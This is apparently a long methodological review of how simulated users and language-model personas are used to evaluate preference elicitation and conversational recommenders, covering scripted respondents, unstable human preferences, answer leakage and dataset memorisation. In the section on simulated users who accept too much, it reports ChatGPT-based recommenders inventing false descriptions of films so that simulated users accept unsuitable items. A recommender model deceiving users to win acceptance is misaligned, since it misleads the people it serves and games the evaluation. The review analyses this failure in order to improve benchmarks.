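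Each synthetic user has 27 attributes, such as a seat preference or a hotel budget, and about half are unknown to the assistant at the start. Every attribute has a true value, a penalty for asking about it, a sensitivity level and a list of the kinds of task it affects. Some attributes affect no tasks and serve as distractors. In the main experiments, when the assistant asks about an attribute, code returns the true value, or a refusal if the attribute is highly sensitive. The respondent is scripted, although a language model words the questions. Scripting lets Wang and colleagues compute exactly how much each answer is worth, but they acknowledge that it can't show how a real user would understand the questions.

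The main score, net utility, adds up the value of the chosen options over ten tasks and subtracts the weighted costs of asking and of disclosing personal information:

| Policy | Questions asked | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 13.5 | 4.918 |
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.289 |
| Current-task valuation | 2.0 | 6.664 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 3.7 | 6.755 |
| Privileged oracle | 2.1 | 7.058 |

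The oracle has access to the hidden answers and the actual future tasks, and computes the best schedule of questions within the budget. The new method closes 61% of the gap between asking nothing and the oracle, and current-task valuation closes 49%. The difference between the two methods is just short of statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It is larger and significant over twenty tasks among users who have at least one preference that is worth asking about only if it will be used repeatedly.

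The remaining gap to the oracle is a poor measure of how much better the questions could be. The oracle has each answer before it asks, so it can skip any question whose answer would change no decision. If an assistant's default guess about the traveller already leads to the right trips, the oracle won't ask her what an hour is worth. An ordinary method doesn't have the answer in advance, so it may ask anyway. Only 3% of the oracle's questions turned out to be useless, compared with 39% of the new method's, and some of that difference would remain however well a method chose its questions. Wang and colleagues say that their experiments can't separate the effect of the oracle's extra knowledge from the effects of weaknesses in their own forecasts, value estimates or timing.

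### What personas add, and what they cost

A persona can give answers that the designer's formula doesn't cover. The traveller, when asked what matters to her, might say that she would pay a bit extra to be home for dinner. The answer is partial because it gives no price, but it introduces arrival time, which the formula for her value of a trip leaves out. Benchmarks of open-ended questions need respondents that can give such answers. If the right answer is a written list, however, the method gets no credit for the reply unless arrival time is on the list.

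A system can ask questions in plain language and keep an explicit error model, without using a persona. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 propose ten features of news articles and put the questions into words. A statistical model chose which pair of options to ask about and used the Bradley-Terry formula to interpret the answer. It kept a set of candidate weight vectors and, after each answer, gave more weight to those that had made the answer likely. The paper calls these candidates "personas", but they are lists of numbers, and no language model plays them. The system was tested on people, about 40 per setting. Given the same questions and answers, the statistical model predicted people's choices between articles better than a prompted language model did.

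That approach works because the answer is still A or B. When a persona replies in free text, nobody has specified how likely it is to make a mistake or on which questions. A researcher could ask the traveller the same question a hundred times and count her choices, but the result would hold only for that wording. *UserBench* also runs GPT-4o at temperature 0, so the model always picks the most probable next word and gives nearly the same reply every time. If that reply is wrong, repeating the run won't average out the error, whereas a Boltzmann-rational respondent draws a new answer each time.

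The respondent's behavior also depends on the prompt and the model. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* varies the persona text to expose weaknesses in assistants. This is useful for stress tests, but it also suggests that results from a single prompt may not hold for others. Li and colleagues name the dated version of GPT-4 that they used to ask questions and predict answers. The *UserBench* configuration lists only "GPT-4o", a name that has covered several versions. In ten years, a formula with published settings will still give the same answers with the same probabilities, but a commercial model may no longer be available.

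### One model in several roles

An elicitation experiment has a questioner, a respondent and a predictor that turns the answers into forecasts. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 as questioner and predictor in their study with people, and in their persona experiment language models also played the respondent. Using models in all three roles is cheap, but a method can then succeed because of associations the models share.

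Suppose the traveller is described only as a consultant who flies every week. The model playing her associates consultants with a high value of time and chooses as if an hour were worth 60 euros. When she mentions her job early in the conversation, the predictor, which is the same model, makes the same association and predicts her choices almost perfectly. A real consultant who valued an hour at 26 euros would expose the mistake, but the experiment includes no such person. Li and colleagues measured the improvement over the predictor's guesses before it saw any answers, which removes guesses that need no information about the user. But the predictor makes this guess only after she mentions her job, so it still counts as successful elicitation.

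In *UserBench*, GPT-4o generated the travel options under human supervision, sorts the assistant's messages and plays the user. It was also one of the assistants tested, and it had the highest score in the main test, 0.329 against 0.317 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o may have been the better assistant, or it may phrase questions in a way that GPT-4o recognises as concrete. The results can't show which explanation is right, because GPT-4o played the user in every conversation. Rerunning the test with another model as the user would show whether the order holds.

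ActiveWebPref avoids most of this problem because code gives the answers and computes the scores. Its weakness is that Qwen3-8B fills every language-model role on the assistant's side. One baseline uses this model to rank the unknown facts by importance and ended up asking about every distractor, which a stronger model might have avoided. Wang and colleagues' own method did no better with Qwen3-8B's forecasts of future tasks than when it treated all kinds of task as equally likely. They name the model's limited capacity as one possible reason.

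Using models from different laboratories, as *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* does for its judges, reduces the influence of any one model's quirks. It helps less against stereotypes that all the models learned from similar text. Taking the right answer from a written plan is safer, because a guess based on a shared stereotype then counts as correct only if it matches the plan.

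### A model told only that it is a Kantian

One of Li and colleagues' example questions is whether a starving person may steal bread that would otherwise go to waste. The persona's only instruction on ethics is that it subscribes to a Kantian code, so it isn't clear that the persona has a preference on this question for an elicitation method to find.

A persona need not have considered a case before, as long as something determines its answer. People also form views on new cases when someone asks, and the traveller's formula covers trips that nobody has yet scheduled. The traveller's w determines the answer, and so does the regular expression in the email task, where anyone can check the model's reply against the pattern. The label "Kantian" determines much less, because Kant asks whether everyone could act on the principle behind an act, and the verdict depends on how one states the principle.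 "Steal when it benefits you" fails the test, but "Take food that nobody will use when you would otherwise die" might pass, and Kantians can disagree about which description of the same act is right.

The model will still give an answer, so any preference has to lie in how it fills the gap. Researchers can test this by rewording the case or changing a morally irrelevant detail, such as the type of bread, and checking whether the verdict stays the same. They can also replace "Kantian" with "utilitarian" to see whether the label affects the verdict at all. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) applies a related test to other attributes, checking files, interface states and actions to see whether a persona governs decisions that nobody prompted it to make.

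A persona that passed these tests would have stable dispositions that an elicitation method could learn, and in that limited sense it would be a user with preferences about new cases. But those preferences would belong to a particular model's reading of one word. A method that predicted them well would have learned how that model applies "Kantian" to stolen bread, which may differ from how Kant or any living Kantian would apply it. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the moral domain was the one where results with personas failed to track results with people. If the persona's verdict instead changed whenever someone reworded the case, there would be no stable preference to learn, and a low score would be little evidence about the method.

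## What a simulated user's known true reward hides

The designer of the simulated traveller writes down w = 26, and anyone running the benchmark can look the number up. Nobody can do that for a real traveller, and Lee and colleagues give this as a reason why a standard benchmark with human feedback is hard to build. Researchers have access to the true reward when they can read and use the function behind a respondent's answers, even if the method under test can't. (A simulated user can also give its target away in conversation, which is a separate problem.)

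Researchers use this access in three ways. They score methods exactly, since calculating the error of 1.5 euros and the regret of 2 euros in the first example requires knowing that w is 26. They generate answers from a function that assigns a value to every possible trip and never changes it. They can also tune a method's settings before any person has answered a question, by running it on thousands of simulated travellers and keeping the settings that give the smallest error in w.

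A study of real people allows none of these uses. Personas fall in between, because researchers can score exactly against the right answer if it is a written list, but the language model's answers may not follow any single reward function. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found large inconsistencies of this kind. The paper also notes that people are inconsistent, so a designer needs to know whether the models are more inconsistent than the people they replace.

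A critic can argue from these differences that simulated users make elicitation methods look better than they are. The argument has four premises: people have no complete stored reward function, some preferences form during questioning, people's held-out choices are noisy, and nobody can tune a method on a real user's true reward. Each premise is at least partly true, but not all of them support the conclusion.

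### Whether people have a complete function

The best-known evidence against a stored reward function comes from gambles. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic reviews a study he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. They offered players one bet with a high chance of a modest win and another with a low chance of a large win. Players chose between the bets, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of those who chose the safer bet, 87% set a higher price on the riskier one, so no single ranking of the bets fits both answers.

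The same thing happens without gambling. In one experiment that Slovic describes, 67% of respondents choosing between two road-safety programmes picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents saw the same programmes with one number missing, and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their numbers implied that only 4% would have chosen the more expensive programme. Slovic concludes that people facing important, complex or unfamiliar options construct their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list".

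A traveller might therefore reveal one value of an hour when she chooses between trips and another when she names the price at which the fast trip stops being worth it. The scripted traveller uses 26 euros for both. This matters little if a method asks only for choices and its estimate is used only to predict them, but it matters a great deal when a method that asks for choices is compared with one that asks for prices. Both methods have the same correct answer when the users are simulated, but they might have different correct answers when the users are people.

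O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, reply that such mismatches don't prove that preferences are unstable. Suppose 100 travellers all prefer the slow trip, but err 10% of the time when choosing and 30% of the time when naming prices. About 90 will choose the slow trip and only about 70 will name prices that favour it, although nobody's preference has changed. O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which combinations of shares, such as 90% and 70%, stable preferences could produce, and compared them with the results of 747 experiments on risk. Under their strictest assumptions, 80% to 90% of the experiments were consistent with stable preferences.

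They acknowledge that that test has little power to detect instability. When they used data that linked each person's choices to the same person's valuations, and assumed normally distributed preferences and errors, they rejected stability in roughly 80% of 84 groups of data, though the rejections could partly reflect the normality assumption. This is evidence against a single stable function for risky choices. But choices were more cautious than valuations in about half the groups and less cautious in the rest, so a designer who wanted to build this instability into a simulated user wouldn't know which way to shift the answers.

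Experience may also make people more like simulated users. Slovic notes that preference reversals finally disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People may have a fairly stable w for a route they book every week, but not for their first long-haul trip with a baby.

### A rule and a verdict that disagree

One participant in Li and colleagues' email task did not answer from a single stored rule for valid addresses. The participant wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk", but later accepted "user@domain.edu". Li and colleagues mention such contradictions as a possible reason why predictions in this domain were slightly worse with written descriptions than with no elicitation, although they say the drop could also be noise.

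It's unclear which answer was the participant's preference. The participant may have wanted to accept .edu addresses all along and forgotten to mention them, may have formed a view only on seeing one, or may have accepted it by mistake. The study scored predictions against the later judgements, so a method that followed the written rule would have lost a point. It would have gained one if the study had treated the written rule as the truth.

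When a persona's rule is a regular expression, the designer has already decided whether general statements or judgements about particular cases take priority. That decision can favour one elicitation method over another, because some methods ask for general statements and others ask for judgements about particular cases.

### Preferences that form during questioning

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take a middle position between stored and constructed preferences. They suggest that people construct preferences when they enter a new domain and develop more stable ones with experience. They tested this with unpleasant noises because they needed a domain in which nobody had experience. Each noise had a loudness, a duration and a number of points that counted towards the listener's pay.

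Their 84 student participants were split into four groups for 20 initial trials. The first group only read descriptions of the noises, the second also heard them, the third chose between two noises when one was clearly the better deal, and the fourth faced trade-offs, such as a louder noise for more points. Everyone then compared ten new noises in all 45 possible pairs. Preferences stabilised fastest in the group that had faced trade-offs. In two further studies, making a choice and repeating choices both increased stability.

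Respondents to an elicitation method such as the halving procedure get much the same training, because they answer questions about trade-offs from the start. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) summarises a related view from the economist Charles Plott, that people discover their own needs through reflection and practice. On either account, two methods could leave the same person with different preferences, or with preferences that are more settled after one method than after the other.

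The simulated traveller has w = 26 before and after every method. A benchmark therefore can't reward a method for helping her work out what she wants, or penalise it for pushing her towards an answer. Some researchers think this help is the main purpose of elicitation. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare preference measurement to architecture rather than archaeology and call for a "building code" for it. If they are right, a good method helps a person build her values well, and the distance between its estimate and a w fixed in advance doesn't measure how well it does that.

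It is less clear how often questioning changes preferences in practice. Li and colleagues compared people who had answered a language model's questions with people who had only written a description of what they wanted. The share who said yes to each test question was similar in both groups, which is some evidence that the model's questions didn't generally push people in one direction. But changes in individuals' preferences could have cancelled out in these shares, and writing a description may itself have led people to form preferences.

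A designer could also script a respondent that learns, for example by letting β rise with every question or letting w drift towards the values the questions suggest. The designer would then have to choose which w is the true one. Scoring against the initial w would count all learning as error, while scoring against the final w would let a method do well by moving w to a value that is easy to find.

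### The ceiling on scores from human choices

Without access to w, a study of people usually scores methods on held-out choices, and people make mistakes in those choices too. Suppose that a traveller answers the same questions on two occasions and repeats her answer 85% of the time. Suppose also that her preferences haven't changed and that she slips with the same probability s on every answer, independently each time. Her two answers agree if she slips both times or neither time, so

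s² + (1 − s)² = 0.85

which gives s of about 8.2%. A model that knew her preferences perfectly would then match only 91.8% of her held-out choices. If a less perfect model predicts her real preference with probability a, it matches her recorded choice when it is right and she doesn't slip, or when it is wrong and she does:

score = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × s

| Share of real preferences predicted correctly | Expected score on recorded choices |
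|---|---|
| 100% | 91.8% |
| 90% | 83.5% |
| 80% | 75.1% |
| 50% | 50.0% |

The slips shrink the gap between the 90% and the 80% method from 10 points to 8.4, which makes it harder to detect. If each method is tested on its own set of independent choices, a study needs about 196 choices per method for an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, and about 364 for the 8.4-point gap.

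A method that predicts 90% of a person's real preferences should score 90%, and exact scoring gives it that score. A human study gives it a lower score because people's held-out choices include slips. Someone who compares 90% in a simulation with 83.5% in a human study could easily blame the simulator for a gap that comes entirely from the scoring. Benchmarks could avoid this confusion by also scoring methods on the simulated users' own noisy held-out choices. Slips in the answers that a method learns from, however, make its estimate worse, and a perfect oracle hides that difficulty.

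Retest studies give some idea of how consistent people are:

- *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Across its two studies, participants changed their answers to controversial cases around 10% to 18% of the time on average.
- *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports, in an updated version, that 200 people gave the same answer two weeks apart on 80% of items in a general social survey. In five economic games, they made the same choice only 53% of the time. Simulations of these people by Claude Opus 5.5, based on interviews, repeated their own answers 96% and 89% of the time.
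- *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) measured how far 2,058 people's answers to 49 items departed from the average answer to each item. Over about four weeks, these departures had a correlation of 0.61 with each other. Under the paper's response model, this means that 61% of the variation between people was stable signal.

The 85% in the example is therefore plausible for two-option questions, but the figure isn't fixed. The calculation doesn't apply directly to survey items with many possible answers, because two mistakes can lead to different wrong answers.

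Its assumptions can fail. If the traveller remembers her first answer and repeats it, mistakes included, the retest makes her look more reliable than she is, and if her preferences have really changed between sessions, it makes her look less reliable than she is. Slips may also be concentrated on close calls, as they are for a Boltzmann-rational respondent, which can change the ranking of methods. Suppose half of the questions are easy and she never slips on them. To repeat 85% of her answers overall, she must slip on 18.4% of the close ones. A method that is right 84% of the time on both kinds of question would then match 77.8% of her answers. A method that is always right on easy questions but right only 60% of the time on close ones would match 78.2%, although its true accuracy is only 80%.

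Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise the more basic objection that some answers don't reflect any preference. They studied the kind of ratings developers use to train language models. They propose that a genuine preference should stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, predict actual behaviour and fit with related attitudes. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from such data, the majority judgement on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also report that the inconsistency was biased in particular directions, which a single rate of independent slips can't represent.

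A retest can also miss problems. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check while answering a different question from the one the researchers intended. Similarly, a traveller who always reads "travel time" as time in the air, without the transfer to the airport, would give highly repeatable answers, but the value of w estimated from them would be wrong for door-to-door trips.

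### Tuning before anyone has answered

Most elicitation methods have settings, such as the assumed β or the strength of the initial guess about the respondent. Lee and colleagues optimised all such settings separately for every algorithm and task. If they judged the settings by the return on the true reward, which is the score their benchmark reports, they used information that nobody would have when training a robot for a real person.

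How useful this information is depends on how close the settings are in accuracy. Suppose a method predicts 80% of the traveller's real preferences with one setting and 78% with another, and the two settings make errors independently. With 10,000 simulated choices scored without error, a researcher would almost always pick the better setting. With 40 held-out choices from one real traveller who mistakenly chooses the less preferred option 8.2% of the time, the researcher would pick it about 57% of the time.

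Defenders of simulation can reply that tuning on simulated users is legitimate as long as it ends before the test. A developer can choose the settings on simulated travellers, freeze them and use them on real ones. If the method works well for the real travellers, it doesn't matter where its settings came from. Developers can also tune without w by choosing the settings that best predict held-out answers from many earlier users. They would then have thousands of answers to tune on instead of the 40 choices above, and slips would matter much less.

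These replies work for settings that suit a whole population, but not for settings chosen separately for each simulated task. A developer facing a new person has no earlier data on her and can't run the method on her a hundred times. A fairer benchmark would therefore tune on one set of simulated users and test on another with different rewards and kinds of error. If the same formula generates the answers in both sets, the settings may still be overfitted to that formula.

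Tuning on the true reward can also distort the comparison between methods. A method with ten settings usually gains more from this tuning than a method with one setting. If neither could be tuned this way in real use, the benchmark overstates the advantage of the method with more settings.

### What only a known answer can test

The strongest argument for a known true reward is that it lets researchers test the inference separately from everything else. If a method predicts a real traveller's choices badly, she may have made a mistake, changed her mind or misunderstood the questions. Her preferences may also depend on something the method's formula leaves out, or the method's calculations may be wrong. Researchers may not be able to tell which of these happened, however many held-out choices they collect from her. But if a simulated traveller with w = 26 answers hundreds of suitable questions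 without error and the method estimates w = 40, the method must be at fault.

With a known answer, researchers can also find errors that don't show up in held-out choices. Suppose a traveller prefers morning flights and doesn't care about speed, but every fast flight in the study leaves in the morning. A method could wrongly attribute her choices to speed and still predict all her held-out choices correctly. It would fail once an airline introduced a fast evening flight. If the traveller is simulated, the researcher can see that the estimated weights are wrong and add a fast evening flight to confirm it.

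This is a good reason to run every new method on simulated users first. But the test can show only that a method finds a stable w from answers with the simulated pattern of errors, and real travellers may not have a stable w or make errors in that pattern.

### Giving people an assigned goal

Some studies use real people but try to keep the true reward known by telling participants what to want. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) did this to test a method that teaches robots which routes a person prefers. The method draws several possible sets of reward weights from its current belief distribution and plans the best route for each. It also changes the environment, for example by turning a grass path into gravel, to find a pair of routes that would reveal the most about the weights.

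Tung and colleagues had 25 people compare routes in two tasks, answering six questions per task for each of three methods. In a tabletop task, a robot carried a cup of coffee, and they assigned participants the goal of keeping it from passing over electronics. In a delivery task, the assigned goal was to avoid asphalt roads, and Tung and colleagues added that crossing grass might use more energy. They then scored each method by the correlation between the rewards it inferred and a "ground-truth" reward that they had written themselves.

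| Method | Tabletop, median correlation | Delivery, median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random routes in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Routes based on the average belief | 0.51 | 0.38 |

All the differences between CRED and the other methods were statistically significant except the one with random routes on the tabletop task.

The design captures more of how people answer than a simulation does, because participants had to understand the pictures, notice what differed between two routes and make up their minds. This mattered for the random routes, which performed no worse than CRED in the simulated delivery task. Tung and colleagues say that people found these routes harder to interpret. A simulated user doesn't have this difficulty because it reads the route's features directly. Participants also rated their mental workload and how easy the comparisons were,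 and they gave CRED the best median ratings on both.

The known answer is less reliable than it looks, because participants received a goal in words while the score used numerical weights. In the delivery task, the designers set these weights at −1 for path length, −5 for distance on asphalt, −2 for grass and −0.1 each for paved and concrete surfaces. A metre of asphalt therefore carried the same penalty as about 5.5 metres of paved road. Participants were told to avoid asphalt, but not to accept a detour of that length to do so.

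Suppose a participant decides to go up to twice as far to avoid asphalt and ignores the other surfaces, which is a reasonable reading of the instruction. If the features vary over equal ranges, her rewards correlate with the designers' at only 0.77, so a method that recovered her weights perfectly would score 0.77, almost exactly CRED's median. CRED may have made mistakes of its own, but the score doesn't distinguish them from differences in how people read the goal. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the scores, since each participant used all three and probably read the goal in much the same way each time.

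Tung and colleagues suggest that some outliers in the tabletop task came from participants who didn't follow the instructions. This explanation is possible only because the study assigned participants a goal, so any influence of their own views counts as an error. In a study of participants' own preferences, not minding coffee near a laptop would be just another preference, and a good method would find it.

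More precise instructions wouldn't solve the problem. If researchers told a participant that an hour is worth 26 euros to her, she could multiply 26 by the hours saved and compare the result with the difference in price, so the study would test her arithmetic. If they told her only that she is in a hurry and on a budget, she would have to weigh time against money as real travellers do, but there would be no correct w to score against. In both cases she would be answering for a traveller the researchers had invented, so the study couldn't show whether the method can measure what an hour is worth to the participant herself.

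## When the simulated user gives the answer away

If a persona traveller's prompt contains w = 26 and a method asks what an hour is worth to her, she may reply "26 euros". The method then gets an exact estimate from a single question, although few real travellers could state such a number. Answer leakage occurs when information about the simulated user's hidden target reaches the method by a route that a real user would not offer. Ordinary answers also carry information about the target, but real users give them too. For example, a traveller who chooses the slow trip reveals that an hour is worth less than 40 euros to her, whether she is real or simulated. Leakage happens inside the conversation, so it is also separate from a researcher's use of w to score or tune a method.

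A scripted respondent that returns only A or B can't leak in this way, but a persona respondent can. The best-documented cases come from conversational recommenders, programs that chat with a user and suggest films or products. The target is usually a particular film, and there are four common routes:

- The simulated user's prompt contains the film's title, and the simulated user names the film or describes it so exactly that no other film fits.
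- The benchmark starts from a recorded conversation in which someone has already mentioned the film.
- The simulated user accepts anything close to the target, which gives the recommender credit for a near miss.
- The models playing the user and the recommender both remember the public dataset that the film comes from, so a vague hint is enough.

*ConvApparel* (2026), a dataset for checking simulated shoppers, lists unrealistic knowledge among the faults of such simulators. Unrealistically good wording can also inflate a score. *AutoSim* (2026) compares search queries from real and simulated users on nDCG, a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1. On a 2024 collection, real users' queries scored 0.02 and those from a default simulator scored 0.15. A developer who required 0.05 before release would therefore have approved a system that fails its users. On an easier 2023 collection, the same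 simulator showed no detectable bias. A leaked target is only one possible cause of such a gap, since a language model may write better queries than people do.

### iEvaLM

In *Rethinking the Evaluation for Conversational Recommendation*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) introduced a simulated user called iEvaLM because the usual tests replayed fixed conversations. In those tests, a recommender reads a recorded conversation and must name the item that a human annotator marked as correct. If it asks a question instead, it gets no reply. Annotators examined 100 of ChatGPT's failures and found that 36% of the responses were requests for clarification.

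iEvaLM lets the conversation continue for up to five rounds. The language model text-davinci-003 plays the user, starting from a conversation in one of two public datasets, ReDial (films) or OpenDialKG (films, books, sports and music). Its prompt lists the target titles and tells it to accept a target, refuse everything else and never state a title directly. It must also give information about the target whenever it refuses a suggestion or the recommender asks about its preferences. Each wrong guess therefore earns the recommender another clue. The recommender's own prompt allows it to suggest titles that have already come up in the conversation.

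The main score, Recall@10, is the share of targets that appear among ten recommended items. On ReDial, ChatGPT's score rose from 0.174 with fixed conversations to 0.440 in free conversation with the simulated user. The score of UniCRS, an older recommender trained on such datasets, rose from 0.215 to 0.317, so ChatGPT overtook it.

Wang, Tang and colleagues also had five people play the user in 100 ReDial conversations. The four recommenders ranked in the same order as with the simulated user and scored slightly higher, such as 0.56 against 0.46 for ChatGPT. But these people received the same instructions as the language model, including the target titles. The comparison therefore supports iEvaLM as a stand-in for someone who already knows which film she wants, but most people who need a recommender don't know that yet.

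### What remained after removing the leaks

Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024), in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?*, reran iEvaLM and noticed target titles in the conversations. Some were in the recorded history, and in other cases the simulated user named the film despite the ban. They then recalculated the scores without the successful conversations in which a title had leaked by either route:

| Recommender | ReDial, Recall@1 | ReDial, Recall@10 | OpenDialKG, Recall@1 |
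|---|---|---|---|
| KBRD | 0.033 → 0.011 | 0.229 → 0.143 | 0.269 → 0.086 |
| BARCOR | 0.032 → 0.032 | 0.190 → 0.187 | 0.273 → 0.198 |
| UniCRS | 0.219 → 0.029 | 0.454 → 0.245 | 0.280 → 0.167 |
| ChatGPT | 0.220 → 0.044 | 0.539 → 0.271 | 0.425 → 0.127 |

The leaks affected the methods' ranking as well as their scores. KBRD scored higher than BARCOR on ReDial's Recall@10 before the correction and lower afterwards. Zhu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT still performs best. This holds for most of their measures, but ChatGPT fell from first place to third on OpenDialKG's Recall@1.

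The main source of leaked answers differed between the datasets. On ReDial, removing successes that came after the simulated user revealed the answer cut UniCRS's Recall@1 from 0.219 to 0.081, while removing those with the answer in the conversation history cut it only to 0.204. On OpenDialKG, the history was the main source. A better simulated user would therefore have helped much more on ReDial than on OpenDialKG.

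The table probably overstates the effect of the leaks, because Zhu and colleagues removed leaked successes but kept leaked failures. Suppose that titles leak in 40 of 100 conversations, and that half of the conversations succeed whether or not a title leaks. Removing the 20 leaked successes leaves 30 successes in 80 conversations, so the score drops from 0.50 to 0.375. Removing all 40 leaked conversations would leave it at 0.50. For this effect alone to explain UniCRS's fall from 0.219 to 0.029, titles would have had to leak in about 89% of conversations. That seems high for a simulated user told not to name them, so the leaks probably did help, but how much is uncertain.

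Zhu and colleagues also counted the turns before each success. A very high share came in the first turn, before the recommender had used any reply from the simulated user. The recommenders also rarely asked questions. Wang, Tang and colleagues had designed iEvaLM to reward interaction, but much of the score reflected how well a recommender interpreted the conversation it was given at the start.

### Repairs and what they give up

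The obvious fix is to hide the target's title from the simulated user. Zhu and colleagues' SimpleUserSim gives it only the target's attributes until the recommender finds the target, and uses separate prompts for small talk, questions and recommendations. On ReDial, removing successes that came after the simulated user gave away the target lowered Recall@50 by at most 0.3%, compared with 7% to 18% for iEvaLM. But the recorded history still contained titles, and the simulated user could still name the target by accident, for example when listing a favourite director's best films. On OpenDialKG, removing such cases lowered ChatGPT's Recall@1 from 0.429 to 0.391.

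After both kinds of leak were removed, ChatGPT's Recall@1 on ReDial was 0.169 with SimpleUserSim and 0.044 with iEvaLM. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to SimpleUserSim giving recommenders more useful replies. Another likely reason is that iEvaLM named the film in some conversations where ChatGPT could have recommended it without help, and the correction discarded those successes.

Hiding the title also makes the target less specific. Suppose the traveller's target is one particular flight, but she knows only that she wants a direct morning departure under 150 euros. If twelve flights fit, a recommender that offers one of the other eleven fails even though it has met all her criteria. *CONCEPT* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by counting every item with the right attributes as a success. It also rewords the attributes, so that "comedy" becomes a "humorous and entertaining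 flick", which stops the simulated user from repeating the dataset's labels. On ReDial, however, each combination of attributes fits at least 50 films. The benchmark can therefore test whether a recommender learns that someone likes a certain mix of genres, but not whether it learns how her taste differs from that of others who like the same mix.

A designer can keep more of a person's taste by describing her through her history. Wang, Tang and colleagues note that some earlier simulated users were built on reviews. Reviews include reasons as well as genres, but they can also contain titles, character names and plot details that identify a film. In *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems*, Nair, Wu and Wang (2026) instead have a language model summarise up to five items from a user's history without naming them. In their example, *The Godfather*, *Goodfellas*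 and *Casino* become a preference for "character-driven crime dramas with moral ambiguity". The summary leaves out anything the sampled items don't show, and a model with detailed film knowledge may still be able to identify the films from it.

Nair and colleagues also score how well a simulated user rejects poor matches. A language model marks each rejection from 0 to 10 on clarity, reasons, tone and how usefully it restates the request without naming a title. This scoring discourages simulated users from accepting everything, but it also rewards refusals that help the recommender. A real person may just say "not that one", which would earn a low mark and give the recommender much less information.

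### Simulated users who accept too much

Citing earlier work, Nair and colleagues report that simulated users accept most suggestions regardless of their stated preferences, while real users reject nearly half. iEvaLM's simulated user has the opposite fault, because it is prompted to refuse every film except the target, however good the others are.

*CONCEPT* shows why an acceptance rate alone can mislead. Its simulated users accepted a recommendation in 64% of OpenDialKG conversations with a ChatGPT-based recommender, but in only 0.26% of those with UniCRS. Yet the two recommenders suggested a suitable item in nearly the same share of conversations, 44% and 45%, although ChatGPT had less time to do so because an acceptance ended the conversation. But ChatGPT's explanations scored much higher for persuasiveness, at 4.48 out of 5 compared with 1.06 for UniCRS. Of the items that the simulated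 users accepted from ChatGPT, 75% did not match their preferences.

ChatGPT's explanations often included invented details that made unsuitable items look suitable. A simulated user who wants a comedy might reject a film when the recommender describes it as a war drama, but accept it when the recommender falsely calls it a comedy. Only checking the film itself would reveal the mismatch.

Huang and colleagues blame the recommender for using deceptive tactics. A simulated user that believes a false description may be realistic, since a person who hasn't seen the film couldn't check the description either. But the person would find out when she watched the film, and the simulated conversation ends before that. A benchmark that treats acceptance as success therefore rewards a recommender for misdescribing films, whether or not its simulated users are as trusting as people.

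### When the models remember the dataset

None of these repairs prevents memorisation, in which a model has learned the benchmark's data during training. A researcher can search a transcript for leaked titles, but memorised data is stored in the model's weights and may leave no trace in the transcript. In one ReDial conversation, a user asks for a film like *Super Troopers*, and the recorded answer is *Police Academy*. A recommender that remembered this pair could give the right answer without learning anything about the user, and its answer would look like good judgement.

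In Wang, Tang and colleagues' test, ChatGPT did not do this and instead suggested *Beerfest*, *The Other Guys* and *Hot Fuzz*. Used on its own with the fixed ReDial conversations, it named the target first 3.4% of the time, compared with 5.0% for UniCRS. These results suggest that the 2023 model couldn't recite much of the dataset in response to such prompts, but they are weak evidence about later models.

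In *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of memorisation by deliberately inducing it in Vicuna-7B, an open language model. They trained the model on 10% of a recommendation dataset, including test data, mixed with six times as much data from other sources. They then ran seven recommendation methods with both the original and the contaminated model, using film ratings from MovieLens and book ratings from Amazon. Accuracy was higher with the contaminated model in six of the fourteen comparisons and lower in eight. On the book data, BinLLM's score fell from 0.821 to 0.746, on a measure where 0.5 is chance, while PersonPrompt's rose from 0.721 to 0.771 and overtook it.

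Contamination can therefore change which method scores best, and subtracting a fixed amount from every score won't correct for it. But most of the added data came from unrelated datasets, which may explain many of the losses. The experiment also tested the effects of deliberate contamination, not how much released models have memorized, and it had no simulated users. If a language model plays the user, what it has memorized could also matter, because it might describe a film in phrases that the recommender learned from the same source.

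### A test with fictitious items

Researchers can test for memorisation by replacing each target with an invented film that has the same genre, length, period and style, but a new title and an invented cast. They should also replace the other films in the catalogue, since a single unfamiliar title would stand out. Every title in the recorded history should be changed or deleted too. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation* (2024) lists items outside the models' training data among the cases its tests do not cover.

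Invented films do not stop a simulated user from naming its target, so the researchers also need to vary whether it sees the title. Suppose the four combinations give these scores:

| What the simulated user sees | Real films | Invented films |
|---|---|---|
| Title and attributes | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Attributes only | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Showing the title adds about 0.15 in both columns, while using real films adds 0.05 or 0.06. Most of the inflation in this example would therefore come from the simulated user revealing the film, and hiding the title would remove that part. If the difference between the columns were the larger one, hiding the title would remove little of the inflation.

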